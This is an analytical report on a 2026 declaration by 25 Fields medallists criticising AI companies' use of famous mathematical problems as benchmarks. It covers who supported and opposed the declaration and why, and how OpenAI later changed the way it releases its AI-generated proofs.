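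If so, mathematicians have long given prizes for residue. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the English mathematician G. H. Hardy, who thought that exposition and criticism were "work for second-rate minds". Bessis writes that mathematicians complain about this attitude in private, and know that much of the hard work goes into making sense of existing results, but still compete in public to prove theorems first. This complicates the Everest comparison, which treats the climb as the valuable part, because careers in mathematics have depended on reaching the summit. It also makes it harder to find people for Nguyen's village, since explaining a machine's proof brings little prestige.

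Gans makes a similar objection, writing that an outsider who saw a million-dollar prize for a solution would not guess that the journey mattered. He adds that nobody excluded computers from the competition, and that people had worked on Navier–Stokes for so long that any benefits of the journey must have come already. He is right about computers, but the Clay Institute's rules require more than an answer. A solution must appear in a suitable publication, and the mathematical community must generally accept it after at least two years. The journey was also still bringing benefits, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa made their advance only a few years ago.

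#### Climbing after the helicopter

The French pilot Didier Delsalle landed a helicopter on the summit of Everest in May 2005, but hundreds of climbers still reach the top on foot in a typical year. This is good evidence for Gans's view that people can go on "solving it themselves", at least when they enjoy it and other people admire them for it. People have also kept playing chess since computers overtook them.

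Doctoral students in mathematics differ from tourists on Everest because a thesis normally has to contain something new. A student may learn as much as ever by working on a solved problem, but cannot submit the result. The student also has to choose a problem that will still be open in four or five years, and the companies do not announce which problems they will try next. In Yicai, Liu asks whether people will still go through the training that produces understanding and new questions if they can get the answers directly. Under the present rules, many students who did so would be taking a serious risk.

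Universities made those rules and could change them. A department could award a doctorate for finding the idea in a machine's proof and explaining it well enough for others to use. Tsimerman might not enjoy writing such a thesis, and Hardy would have despised it. But it would give students the kind of incentive Gans says they need to work through a proof that a machine has already found.

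## Who supported the declaration, and why?

Within six days, more than 7,400 people had endorsed the medallists' call for both universities and AI companies to change, according to Quanta Magazine. Few of them told a reporter why. The best evidence of their reasons comes from a handful of interviews, essays that younger mathematicians published over the summer, and the new Association for Human Mathematics, which asks its members to do more than sign.

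### What the signatures can show

On the day of publication, Tao invited others to sign, as the Leiden Declaration's drafters had done in June. On 18 September, Proofs and Prompts reported "over 7000" signatures, slightly fewer than Quanta had reported the day before, probably because the Proofs and Prompts editors had checked the list earlier. Both counts date from the declaration's first week, and the total has probably grown since.

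The Leiden Declaration had gathered fewer names in over three months. An undated count on its *Signatories* page is 4,487. The medallists had advantages unrelated to tone, so the gap is not good evidence that mathematicians prefer the angrier text. They published three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, when the profession was talking about AI, and they had 25 famous names at the top. They also ask nothing in particular of individual mathematicians, whereas the Leiden Declaration recommends that mathematicians disclose their own use of AI.

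Quanta calls the endorsers "researchers", which is probably true of most of them. The Leiden list gives some idea of who signs such declarations. Its first few entries include a doctoral student in Portugal, a professor at a community college in California and a member of a social sciences faculty in Jerusalem. Some names carry an ORCID, an identification number for researchers, and at least one has a verified email address, but others have neither. The medallists may check names differently, but people who sign an open list choose themselves, so nobody can treat them as a representative sample of the profession.

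The list also has no column for people who disagree. The American Mathematical Society alone has about 30,000 members, so most of the world's mathematicians had not signed after a week. Some of them must have opposed the declaration, while others had not heard of it, were too busy or never sign petitions, and the list cannot tell these people apart. Gowers had to write a blog post to make his refusal known. (Tao republished it on his own blog the same day.)

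Fewer than 70 people have ever won the Fields Medal and about 20 of them have died, so the 25 who signed make up about half of the living medallists. That is a remarkable level of agreement for a text written in about a week. Apart from Gowers, it is hard to say how many of the other half refused to sign and how many missed the email.

The signatures don't show why people signed. Someone who wants AI out of mathematics altogether could have signed, and so could someone who uses it every day and is angry about missing citations. The list does show that several thousand people were willing to criticise AI companies under their own names, which would have been surprising a few months earlier.

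### From private doubts to public criticism

Konstantin Kakaes's sources had kept their doubts about AI off the record the previous winter and spring, and he writes in Quanta Magazine that he was "struck by how guarded they were". He does not say what they were afraid of. They may have worried about losing research money or access to the best models, or about seeming unable to keep up.

Some of this caution lasted until the end of the summer. *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying* (Allison, 2026), published eleven days before the declaration, quotes a mathematics professor who called Jacob Tsimerman's move to OpenAI "a dick move", but only off the record. This is weaker evidence of caution than Kakaes's, because people usually prefer to insult colleagues anonymously.

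Joshua Grochow, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder who also works in mathematics, was among those who spoke openly in the same article. He said the companies care about mathematics because it lets them tell the public that they have solved "the intellectually hardest thing ever" and can therefore solve everything. He also told Allison that the models could produce "real math" that they had not produced before, and that they were undeniably useful, though people could dispute how useful. This view is close to the medallists' position, but he spoke before they published the declaration, and the article does not show whether he later signed it.

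Grochow's account of the pitch points to a difficulty for the medallists, because honest critics of AI companies now have to begin by acknowledging abilities that the companies could use in their advertising. Gowers, who had helped to verify one of OpenAI's proofs, had written that humans would probably find it very difficult to compete with AI at solving mathematical problems. Allison calls this assessment "a marketing coup" for companies like OpenAI. The same could be said of the declaration, in which 25 Fields medallists certify that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields.

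Mathematicians' experience with the models was often mixed. Miek Messerschmidt of the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg gave Anthropic's Claude a problem that had stumped him, and it found a solution within 30 minutes. He was relieved that he "didn't have to go down this dead end any more", but disconcerted by what the model could do so quickly. The medallists fear that people will miss what they would have learned on the way to a solution, but Messerschmidt's relief suggests that much of that work leads to dead ends, some of which teach nothing.

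Supporters who explained themselves after 11 September gave different reasons. Sang-il Oum, in South Korea, welcomed the declaration because AI results arrive without the slow work of improving and explaining them, and Hyunwoo Kwon worried about students who skip their exercises. Naomi Sweeting talked more about power than proofs, telling Howlett that the feeling against the current relationship with AI companies had "been building for a while now". If she is right, the Navier–Stokes result prompted people to say what they already believed, which would help explain how the list filled so quickly.

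### The essays of the summer

Most of the critics who wrote at length that summer had far less job security than a Fields medallist. According to Kakaes, the first was arguably Kirwin Hampshire, the graduate student who called the Leiden Declaration a "well-muffled scream" in his essay *The Dark Night of Mathematics*. The phrase implies that the declaration's drafters were more alarmed than they let on, which fits what Kakaes noticed in his interviews. Hampshire might say the same of the medallists, who open forcefully but then concede that AI could be helpful and don't ask anyone for anything specific.

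Tasmin Chu called for a boycott of AI for proving new theorems, which would leave mathematicians free to use models for other purposes. The proposal was aimed at mathematicians, whereas the medallists blamed companies. A boycott could not have prevented the Navier–Stokes result, because OpenAI's agents produced the proof without customers. But it would deprive AI companies of paying users and of testimonials from well-known researchers. Chu wanted to use this leverage, which the medallists had not used.

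Max Weinreich goes further still, declaring "total opposition to the use of artificial intelligence in mathematics". He disagrees with the medallists on principle, since they think AI could enhance genuine study and understanding. His position is easy to apply because nobody needs to decide which uses are harmless, but it would also forbid a use that helps a student to understand an old proof, which is what the medallists want more of.

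Iris Shi had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Florida when she published *No Country for Mediocre Mathematicians* in mid-August. She complained that on an ordinary working day, a language model now makes the easy, incremental progress while she is left "washing its Godawful prose out of a report". Most mathematicians never solve a famous problem. They build careers out of small results, which is the work she describes losing.

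The medallists say little about how much routine work researchers should hand over to AI. Their complaint concerns landmark problems and the companies that race to solve them. If every company agreed to leave those problems alone, Shi's day would be the same, because the model she describes was already helping with research that no company would bother to announce. A rule about benchmarks cannot settle how much of that work to hand over. Researchers, their supervisors and their employers would have to decide that, and Shi's essay shows why it is hard to do alone, since she disliked the arrangement but was working within it anyway.

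A few days before her essay appeared, five young mathematicians had launched Proofs and Prompts as a place for mathematicians to discuss what AI means for their subject. It is not a campaign against AI, and the ten pieces it published between 8 and 12 September include *A somewhat optimistic view of AI in mathematics*, *Protesting the protests* and *How to welcome LLM use into student research mentorship*. The editors also published an open letter about an event called the Mathathon and, on the same day, Mathathon's reply.

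On 30 August the site published a critique of AI by Hugo Duminil-Copin of the University of Geneva, who won the Fields Medal in 2022. Twelve days later he was one of the 25 signatories. As a medallist he could have published the article in almost any newspaper, but he chose a site that people at the start of their careers had set up only weeks before. That gives a little support to Kakaes's view that younger writers had prepared the ground for the declaration.

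### The Association for Human Mathematics

Endorsers of the declaration made no promises, but a second group, formed in the same week, asks its members to make some. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) describes itself as a collective of mathematicians at all career stages in its announcement, which Proofs and Prompts received on 11 September and published the next day. The association's main goal is to protect mathematics and mathematicians "from the jaws of AI companies". Joining is free, but members publicly promise to turn down jobs at AI companies and to publish nothing written by an AI model. They can also promise not to use AI in "core mathematical activities".

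These commitments would exclude several people mentioned in this report. Tsimerman could not join while he works for OpenAI, nor could Levent Alpöge while he works for Anthropic. Tristan Buckmaster, who has the best-known grievance against OpenAI, would have broken the second commitment with the machine-written paper he apologised for. The association does not represent everyone with a grievance against OpenAI, because it also objects to how many mathematicians now work.

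Sweeting told Howlett that "we're trying to build a future that's good for humans and good for mathematics". Howlett introduces her only as an early signatory of the declaration, but he quotes her right after describing the association, so "we" probably includes it. She states the goal much more gently than the association does. Her wording also leaves room for AI, which might well be part of a future that is "good for mathematics".

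On its website, the Association for Human Mathematics repeats the medallists' main charge, that the industry has chosen mathematics to advertise its products regardless of the consequences for the subject. But it also says that AI tools themselves "pose a fundamental threat to scientific practice", and it objects to the industry's effects on the environment and the economy. Many of the headlines that misrepresented the medallists would have described the association's position accurately. Le Fil IA's "AI threatens scientific practice", for example, closely matches the association's statement of purpose. Journalists who treated the two groups as one attributed the association's opinion to the medallists.

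The association's practical plans are more modest than its language. It has set up working groups to propose policies, mainly on teaching, hiring and journals, which mathematicians control. A journal can refuse machine-written submissions and a department can decide what it rewards when it hires, regardless of what OpenAI does. The medallists said that mathematicians must act but did not say how to begin, and a committee on journal policy is a sensible place to start.

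By 21 October the association had 1,008 members, 654 of whom did without AI in their research, according to *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026), an article on the French site Actu Alt Plus. These 654 were presumably the members who had made the third commitment. The other 354, about a third, had kept open the option of using AI, even though the association was founded to resist AI companies. The figures are therefore less clear-cut than the article's headline, which says that all 1,008 refuse OpenAI's AI.

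The association also attracted far fewer people than the declaration. After nearly six weeks, it had about one member for every seven people who had endorsed the medallists' text in six days. Part of the gap must come from publicity, since the association had no group of medallists to announce it. Its demands probably explain much of the rest. Chu's boycott would need large numbers to work, and 654 people are not many in a profession where, according to Kakaes, many and perhaps most researchers are coming to rely on the leading models.

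On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 files containing solutions to many mathematical problems. The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics made its most direct demand when its communications group urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, though the medallists had not suggested cutting ties with any company. The group called the release "a demonstration of power" and wrote, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" (*Statements*, 2026).

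The statement is less convincing on the mathematics. It describes the manuscripts as "purporting" to contain solutions and denies that they advance the subject. Yet the release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely computers can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, found a completely new construction in the proof, which is one of the things the medallists hope a solution will bring. The association's complaint about 700 files arriving at once is much stronger, because nobody can absorb that many.

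The association cites in support the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, nine unpaid scholars who came together after OpenAI approached some of them about forming an advisory board. They chose to be independent of the company and were advising it on how to release its results. By the association's account, they opened their first statement by saying that companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models at all, a specific request that the declaration does not make. One of the nine is Gowers, who had declined to sign the declaration.

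## Who disagreed with it, and why?

Timothy Gowers did not sign the declaration, although he agreed with much of it. Maxim Kontsevich and Curt McMullen, who won Fields Medals alongside him in 1998, both signed. The other people who published objections in the following week also agreed with the medallists in part, accepting that understanding matters in mathematics. They disputed that it is every mathematician's main goal, that AI companies are the root cause of the problem, or that the companies' decisions will determine what happens next.

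### Gowers and the problem-solvers

Gowers agrees with the medallists about what mathematicians stand to lose. He opens his post of 17 September with his boyhood attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate their point about learning from problems. When he later studied difference sequences and polynomials, he understood them much better than he would have without the "happy hours" he had spent playing with them.

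He also agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but offers "a slightly different analysis" of it. He had responded to the Leiden Declaration the same way in July, setting out his own position in a blog post instead of signing. He does not want readers to place him in an opposing camp because he fears that mathematicians could become bitterly divided.

Gowers expected some people to dismiss him as a friend of the industry, so he listed his connections. He knows people in OpenAI's mathematics group, has tried some of its models a few days before their release, and gets its Pro models free, but the company has never paid him. He also has a group in Cambridge that works on automatic theorem proving, which he considers a reason to be against AI rather than for it. The group studied how people find proofs so that computers could learn to do the same. Language models now find proofs without using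 the group's insights, which has removed one of the main motivations for its work.

Gowers did not sign mainly because the declaration calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. He thinks mathematicians range from those who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want to understand, and value problems because working on them helps. He worries that the declaration could imply that a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, have the wrong temperament.

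Gowers had described this division in his 2000 essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, where he asked whether people solve problems to understand mathematics better or try to understand mathematics to get better at solving problems. Most mathematicians would see some truth in both answers, but the medallists made one of them the goal of the whole profession.

This disagreement concerns the diagnosis as well as the wording. Someone who mainly wanted to know whether the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up wanted the same thing as OpenAI, and got an answer on 8 September. Someone who wanted to be the first to find out has lost a race. Neither person's goal conflicts with the company's in the way the medallists describe. Gowers says his attitude is very similar to the one Jacob Tsimerman, another medallist who did not sign, had described on Twitter.

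The medallists could reply that they describe their community as people with many approaches "joined by core values". Two of the 25, James Maynard and Maryna Viazovska, are famous for solving concrete problems about the gaps between prime numbers and the densest way to pack spheres, and they evidently did not find the text insulting. Most of the practical complaints also hold despite Gowers's objection, since problem-solvers need well-trained students, time to study new methods and credit for earlier work as much as anyone does. But the medallists' claim to speak for the goals of "the mathematical community" as a whole looks weaker. They would have lost very little by calling understanding "a primary goal" instead of "the primary goal".

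Gowers suspects that most signatories care more about what mathematicians understand collectively than about what any individual understands. Peter Scholze's praise for the Leiden Declaration supports this. The University of Edinburgh reported him as saying that the goal of research is human understanding, and that mathematics can therefore thrive only in a community of human mathematicians.

Tao republished Gowers's post, which suggests that he took the disagreement seriously, but none of the 25 seems to have published a direct reply.

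### Have standards of understanding always changed?

The day after Gowers's post, Proofs and Prompts published two responses and also recommended his. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind had already posted one of the two on X. He grants that "the true value of mathematics lies in understanding", but predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argues that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their view of what counts as understanding, and even of what counts as a valid proof. They began with geometric constructions, then accepted symbolic calculation, numerical algorithms, computer-assisted proofs, and arguments too long for any one person to absorb.

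Nguyen expects AI proofs to be the next stage of mathematics. He argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they don't fully understand, so a computer-checked AI proof adds to what they can use. He also sees an advantage in having more proofs than people can study, because mathematicians will have to decide what is worth understanding.

Nguyen's main example, the classification of finite simple groups, is less reassuring than he suggests. Mathematicians announced that the proof was complete in the early 1980s, but one large gap remained until 2004. Few specialists know how the whole argument fits together, and a small team has spent decades writing a shorter version, partly so that this knowledge is not lost when they die. They are trying to preserve what the medallists call "the crucial human transmission chain between mathematicians". A community can interpret an enormous proof,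 as Nguyen says, but mathematicians have had trouble preserving their understanding of even this one.

Nguyen also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Nature is full of things nobody understands, and he thinks anyone who believes that mathematical truths exist independently of us should welcome a machine that finds useful ones. A month earlier, Collas described human understanding as a collective way of "deciphering the world and acting upon it". On that view, understanding is hardly a luxury, even for people who only want useful results. An engineer can apply a theorem without knowing the proof, but somebody has to recognise that the theorem fits the problem.

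Nguyen then compares famous mathematical problems with finding longitude at sea, which once attracted enormous intellectual effort and large rewards. Satellites now tell us where we are without any expertise on our part, and he writes that nobody mourns the change. But GPS gives navigators what they wanted, the ship's position, whereas the medallists deny that a true/false answer is what mathematicians want. And some navigators did miss the old skill. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly in case an enemy disabled GPS, and could do so because some people still knew how to navigate that way.

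Nguyen's argument is stronger when he says that it would be a discovery if celebrated problems turned out not to need exceptional human ingenuity. The medallists start from almost the same observation, that a solution no longer guarantees a new human insight. Nguyen is curious about "what lies beyond", while the medallists worry about who will be trained to explore it. He does not mention students, citations or plagiarism, though the complaints about citations and plagiarism are among those that apply most directly to companies like his employer.

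### Did mathematicians create the problem themselves?

The second response came from M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, who was "completely dissatisfied" with the declaration, mainly because of what it leaves out. To the claim that companies and mathematicians have different goals, Doğan answers, "Well, of course", since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are corporations and nobody had reason to expect them to share the profession's aims. Doğan thinks the medallists make mathematicians look "incredibly naïve" by complaining about the difference, especially since Tao had spent several years encouraging colleagues to engage with AI.

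That is a little unfair, because people can object to the harm a company does without having thought that it shared their goals. But Doğan is right that the difference in goals is not much of an argument by itself. The medallists need to show harm, and they offer little evidence of it.

Doğan agrees that understanding why a theorem is true matters more than knowing that it is, but points out that mathematicians do not hire or promote people on that basis. Committees judge postdocs by their publication lists, departments count papers and citations, and journals compete for results. Doğan finds it strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Doğan thinks twenty-five Fields medallists wasted a chance to use their authority to push for different rewards.

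What mathematicians write about themselves supports this. The essayist in Boston Review reports that nine out of ten grant proposals sent to the US National Science Foundation from the essayist's department that year used the word "understand" in the abstract, often in the first sentence. This is only one department, and people choose their words carefully when they ask for money. Still, mathematicians who apply for grants to understand something are then judged largely on what they publish.

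Bessis gives a more personal example, what he calls his best theorem, which he never wrote down. He saw the proof one morning while preparing a talk in Lausanne, after he had left academia to found a company. He added the result as an informal remark at the bottom of his last slide, hoping that a young mathematician would one day make it part of a broader theory. He now thinks this was stupid, because "by claiming the result" he had removed anyone else's incentive to write it up.

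The medallists don't explain how mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground", and Bessis's story is the best available explanation. An announcement can stop people from working on the ideas around a result, even if nobody has explained those ideas properly. But no AI company was involved with the theorem in Lausanne. By Bessis's account, nobody wrote it up because the credit had already gone to the person who announced it first. His story therefore supports the medallists' view that the danger is real, but it also supports Doğan's view of what causes it.

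The medallists' text does include mathematicians among those who must act. On the day Doğan's response appeared, Tao, one of the signatories, published a specific proposal on his blog, in a guest post by Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos. In *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026), he asks what should replace proofs as a proxy for understanding. He wants universities to give new and compelling "motivated explanations" credit similar to that for solving an open problem. Mathematicians call an argument motivated when readers can see why anybody would think of it. Sanderson adds that the change would help outsiders, who may believe that machines have made mathematicians obsolete, see what mathematicians contribute.

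His proposal answers Doğan's complaint quite well, but it may not work for long. Doğan also questions the assumption that AI will excel at proving theorems and little else. If models learn to write good motivated explanations, a person could submit one without understanding it, and the new proxy would fail like the old one. Tao's later idea of judging mathematicians at the blackboard is safer, because colleagues can question the person at the board.

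### Cowen on who decides the outcome

The economist Tyler Cowen objected to a different sentence. The medallists write that the decisions of "the humans in control of this new technology" will largely determine whether AI benefits mathematics or destroys it. Cowen replies that "there is no actual argument for that proposition". He expects the outcome to depend mainly on how well mathematicians adapt. In his view, nothing prevents them from giving status, pay and promotions to people who work out what we still don't understand after an AI has proved a theorem.

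Cowen is right that the medallists give no argument at that point, though they provide material for one elsewhere. Companies choose which problems to attack, when to announce a solution and how long to spend on the write-up and the citations, and these choices clearly affect mathematicians. But to justify "in large part", the medallists would have to compare these choices with those that universities and journals make, which they do not do. Cowen does not make the comparison either, and he offers his own view as what he "would sooner expect". He also leaves out the sentence just before the one he quotes, in which the medallists say that their profession will need to adapt.

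Cowen explains why he is hopeful by referring to an 1850 essay by the French economist Frédéric Bastiat on "what is seen and what is not seen". In its best-known example, a boy breaks a shopkeeper's window. Everyone sees the glazier earn money from the repair, but nobody sees the shoes that the shopkeeper would otherwise have bought. Bastiat argued that people likewise notice the worker who loses a job to a machine, but not the work that somebody else gets when the machine's owner spends the savings. Cowen expects AI to bring enormous benefits to economics even though today's economists cannot foresee most of them.

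Cowen applies the argument to himself first. Economists learn to think about the effect of one more unit of something, which they call marginalism, and he has written a book about it. He writes that fewer economists may soon carry these ideas in their heads, because an AI can instantly give them the right answer. He finds this disturbing and admits that much of his status depends on particular ways of economic thinking. He also expects AI to become a better columnist and blogger than he is, and says it is up to him to find another way to contribute.

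Cowen says he does not accept the most cynical interpretations of the declaration, but his admission raises the question of how much of the medallists' worry is about status. Others later raised a similar question on Tao's blog. *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era* (Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue, 2026) suggests that if mathematicians cannot separate the worth of their work from results and displays of individual ability, the fault may lie in how they think about the work. The medallists could fairly reply that they will keep their medals whatever happens, and that the students they worry about have far more to lose.

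Bastiat's distinction does not settle the matter either. Losses can also be unseen, as in Gans's example of the library shelves, and Bastiat tells us to look for hidden effects but not whether they will add up to a gain or a loss.

Cowen also gets the timing wrong. Mathematicians had been complaining since at least June, but he calls the complaint "oddly early" and rephrases it as a dislike of the first week or two of an intellectual revolution. His advice is also in some tension with his prediction. He wants mathematicians to reward people who fill gaps in understanding, but he thinks it likely that somebody will use AI to produce and teach more understanding, in which case AI may fill many of those gaps.

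The number theorist Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago accepts much of the medallists' complaint and disagrees with Cowen about the companies, but he agrees with Cowen about where mathematicians should direct their efforts. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (Calegari, 2026), he calls OpenAI's October release of papers "a watershed in the history of mathematics". He says the papers contain "tremendous ideas" but are "atrociously written", break the profession's rules on attribution and are sometimes wrong. Yet he thinks mathematicians should concentrate on how they hire, publish and train students, because they have much more control over these things than over "trillion-dollar companies".

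Calegari is also more hopeful than the medallists about how much fertile ground would remain. His example is the Langlands program, a network of conjectures connecting number theory with other parts of mathematics. He writes that even if AI had solved every problem in it, saying that this had "solved number theory" would be as naive as saying that the periodic table solved chemistry. The periodic table gave chemists much more to do.

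### Litt's positive vision

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto shares the medallists' concern for human understanding but blames the technology. Two days after the declaration, he wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) that "the basic issue is not the labs' behavior, ethical or not". Gowers, who considers Litt one of the wisest commentators on the subject, waited until he had finished his own post to read the essay, and then found significant overlap.

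Litt used to expect less of AI. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* describes how he began a social media thread in March 2025 to challenge what he saw as overblown predictions. The thread led to a bet on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, and by August 2026 he had conceded. That month he spoke at OpenAI's meeting on the future of mathematics, where Sébastien Bubeck had asked him to describe a future everyone would like to avoid. In *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), he imagines mathematical progress stalling even though AI has become far better at it than people. He stresses that this is not a prediction, but in his September essay he calls it plausibly the default if academic mathematics does not adapt.

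In that essay, Litt tests the idea that mathematicians exist to prove theorems. He imagines a monkey that applies the rules of deduction to the standard axioms over and over, without attending to what any of it means. It would produce theorems, but nobody would care about them. He then imagines a very clever monkey that understands its results, explains them beautifully, concentrates on questions that interest people and asks deep new ones. He thinks human mathematicians would still be needed, because the monkey's answers would not in themselves give any person understanding. If people value understanding, he expects the explosion of new mathematics to create more need for mathematicians than ever.

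Litt wants to keep seminars where people learn together, chance conversations that spark an idea, and students who knock on a professor's door. He is much less attached to journals, peer review and the profession's role as a gatekeeper. AI systems can already produce fairly good results for a few dollars, so he thinks it absurd to expect anything like the present arrangement to survive. Some mathematicians seem to hope that AI companies will lose interest in mathematics, or that a financial bubble will burst. Litt thinks neither would restore the old conditions.

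He also advises against rewarding whatever AI still does badly, such as exposition or theory-building, because the models improve faster than universities change their rules. Events since August support him. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026), Gowers reasoned that language models could not yet be better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because models that fast would already have produced much more of a flood of results. He said he expected the post to date quickly. *OpenAI横扫100多道世界难题，他却说：数学才刚开始* (机器之心, 2026) reports that on 21 September OpenAI announced that a model it had begun training on 28 August had solved more than 100 world-class problems. The much larger October release came less than eight weeks after Gowers's post. The flood of results has now arrived, though it does not prove that the models are better at everything.

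The medallists can defend some of their complaints against Litt, but not all. People at OpenAI, not the technology itself, were responsible for putting thousands of agents on Navier–Stokes within days of a rumour and for publishing without naming Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so better behaviour could have prevented much of the dispute over credit. Litt is more convincing about the training of students and the large number of weak papers. A student can ask a model to do an exercise whether or not its maker is trying to solve a Millennium problem, and the untrained authors whom Sang-il Oum described needed only an AI subscription to produce their papers.

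Tao, who signed the declaration, had started from a premise much like Litt's. In his July lecture, quoted by the Simons Foundation, he asked his audience to assume that AI would soon manage "a reasonable fraction of mathematical tasks" and then turned to the profession's goals. He asked more of mathematicians in that lecture than he and the other signatories did in the declaration, which emphasizes companies.

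Antieau (2026), in *Fast math/slow math*, compares mathematics with food to suggest how both sides could get some of what they want. He says most academic mathematicians are slow practitioners at heart, and one of his own favourite activities is reading a single paper over several months. But science and engineering also depend on mathematics, and he thinks mathematicians will not keep their place in society unless they use every available tool. He describes his colleagues' fear as "fundamentally economic", about jobs and funding, which the medallists do not mention. The comparison with food is awkward on this point, because customers are willing to pay the usually higher price of slow food, while his colleagues fear that nobody will pay for slow mathematics.

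### What evidence would help?

Some of these disagreements are about values, but several depend on facts that researchers could collect within a few years.

| Question | Medallists | Critics | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the main goal of mathematics? | Conceptual understanding | It varies from person to person, and many mainly want to solve problems | Surveys of mathematicians; what hiring committees actually reward |
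| Will people absorb AI's proofs? | Only if willing mathematicians have the time | Yes, as they absorb long human proofs | Whether methods from AI proofs turn up in later human papers, talks and courses |
| Does mass production destroy fertile ground? | It could | New results create more to understand | New questions and doctoral theses in fields with many AI results, compared with similar fields without them |
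| Whose decisions matter most? | Largely those of the people who control AI | Largely those of mathematicians | What happens where universities change their rules but companies do not, and the reverse |
| Will explaining remain human work? | Ideas need mathematicians to develop them | AI may learn to explain as well as prove | How well students learn from explanations by people and by AI |

The Navier–Stokes proof is a good test of whether people will absorb AI's results, because OpenAI explained the idea behind it and experts have a reason to care. Perelman's proof needed three years, so 2029 is a reasonable date to check. If mathematicians are using OpenAI's method to solve other problems by then, Nguyen will have a strong case. If only a few specialists have studied it, the medallists will have a strong case, though they would still have to rule out that the method wasn't very useful.

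Cowen expects funding for mathematics and interest in it to rise considerably, at least in the medium term. Government budgets and the number of funded doctoral places will show whether he is right about funding. More funding would not show that people understand more mathematics, since a university could spend a larger budget on access to AI models and hire fewer mathematicians.

Evidence about students may be the easiest to get. A department could divide volunteers at random into two groups, let only one use a language model for its exercises, and give both an oral examination at the end of the year. This would test the worry about training that Gowers shares with the medallists. It would not show whether the point of mathematics is solving problems or understanding them, and Gowers sees no need for everyone to agree about that.

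## How did AI companies respond to the complaint?

No AI company seems to have answered the medallists directly. Searches found no statement about the declaration from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in September 2026. In October, OpenAI changed how it releases mathematical results. It attributed the changes to feedback from academics, who may or may not include the 25 medallists.

### September

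OpenAI spent much of September responding to Tristan Buckmaster. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying it had offered a joint announcement recognising the priority of Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. The medallists' complaint about using famous problems as benchmarks would still apply even if OpenAI had treated both men perfectly.

The company also withdrew its sponsorship of the event at the California Institute of Technology. Сизов dates the withdrawal to Thursday, 10 September, a day before the medallists published anything, though Wallstreetcn put it in the same headline as the declaration.

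Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied to the medallists on X, but he presented the reply as his own opinion, and it doesn't commit Google to anything.

About six weeks before the declaration, OpenAI had set out a position on some of these questions when it released ten results from its model Astra. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people worried about AI's effect on mathematics, including those who signed the Leiden Declaration, and the hope that, for these results, mathematicians would "bring the ideas behind them to life through new research and discovery". The medallists later used nearly the same image when they warned that AI's ideas "would never become fully alive" without willing mathematicians. Both sides thought that people had to do this work, but the medallists objected to companies creating it faster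 than anyone can do it. Ten days after the declaration, OpenAI announced more than 100 further solutions.

### The Advisory Group's requests

In recommendations published on 29 September, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which includes Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, made much more specific requests than the medallists had. First, it wanted companies to stop testing advanced problems on internal models that outsiders cannot use. Companies could still try AI on famous problems, but they would lose their head start because mathematicians could use the same models.

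According to Lü Qian's report in Yicai, *菲尔兹奖得主陶哲轩点名批评OpenAI* (2026), the group also asked companies not to use mathematical results as marketing, and to disclose their prompts, computing costs and failures. A week later, OpenAI released its 719 manuscripts, which cover 372 results, and said it had drawn on the group's advice.

| Request | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on internal models | It had tried an internal model on about 4,000 problems |
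| Publish results as soon as possible | It published them within weeks |
| Disclose prompts | It did so for ten results |
| Disclose costs and failures | It gave an average computing time and the number of problems attempted |
| Formalise proofs that people do not understand | It did so for 300 of the 719 manuscripts |

OpenAI did best on the requests that were easiest for it to meet. It disclosed less about each result in October than it had in August. All ten August solutions came with a narration of the model's thinking, but in October OpenAI provided only ten narrations for 372 results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes these as compressed summaries that OpenAI wrongly calls "reasoning traces".

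They also point out that Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed in, so a person still has to check that this is the statement mathematicians had been trying to prove. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed this for the formalised results. Across all the manuscripts, OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error.

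The AI critic Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI had revealed nothing about its procedure or its failure rate. He was right about the procedure, but the failure rate is easy to estimate. The model produced 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9%. By OpenAI's count, only 63% of those results were complete solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried.

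The Advisory Group did not judge how well OpenAI's release followed the recommendations. Сизов, in another article that appears to come from TechCrunch, quotes the group's view that the mathematical community must do so. The Association for Human Mathematics had already accused OpenAI of ignoring the group's "central premise" and showing "total disregard for the norms of scientific research". The first accusation is accurate, because OpenAI's own announcement described testing internal models on open problems. In the second, the association overlooks the requests that OpenAI did meet, at least in part.

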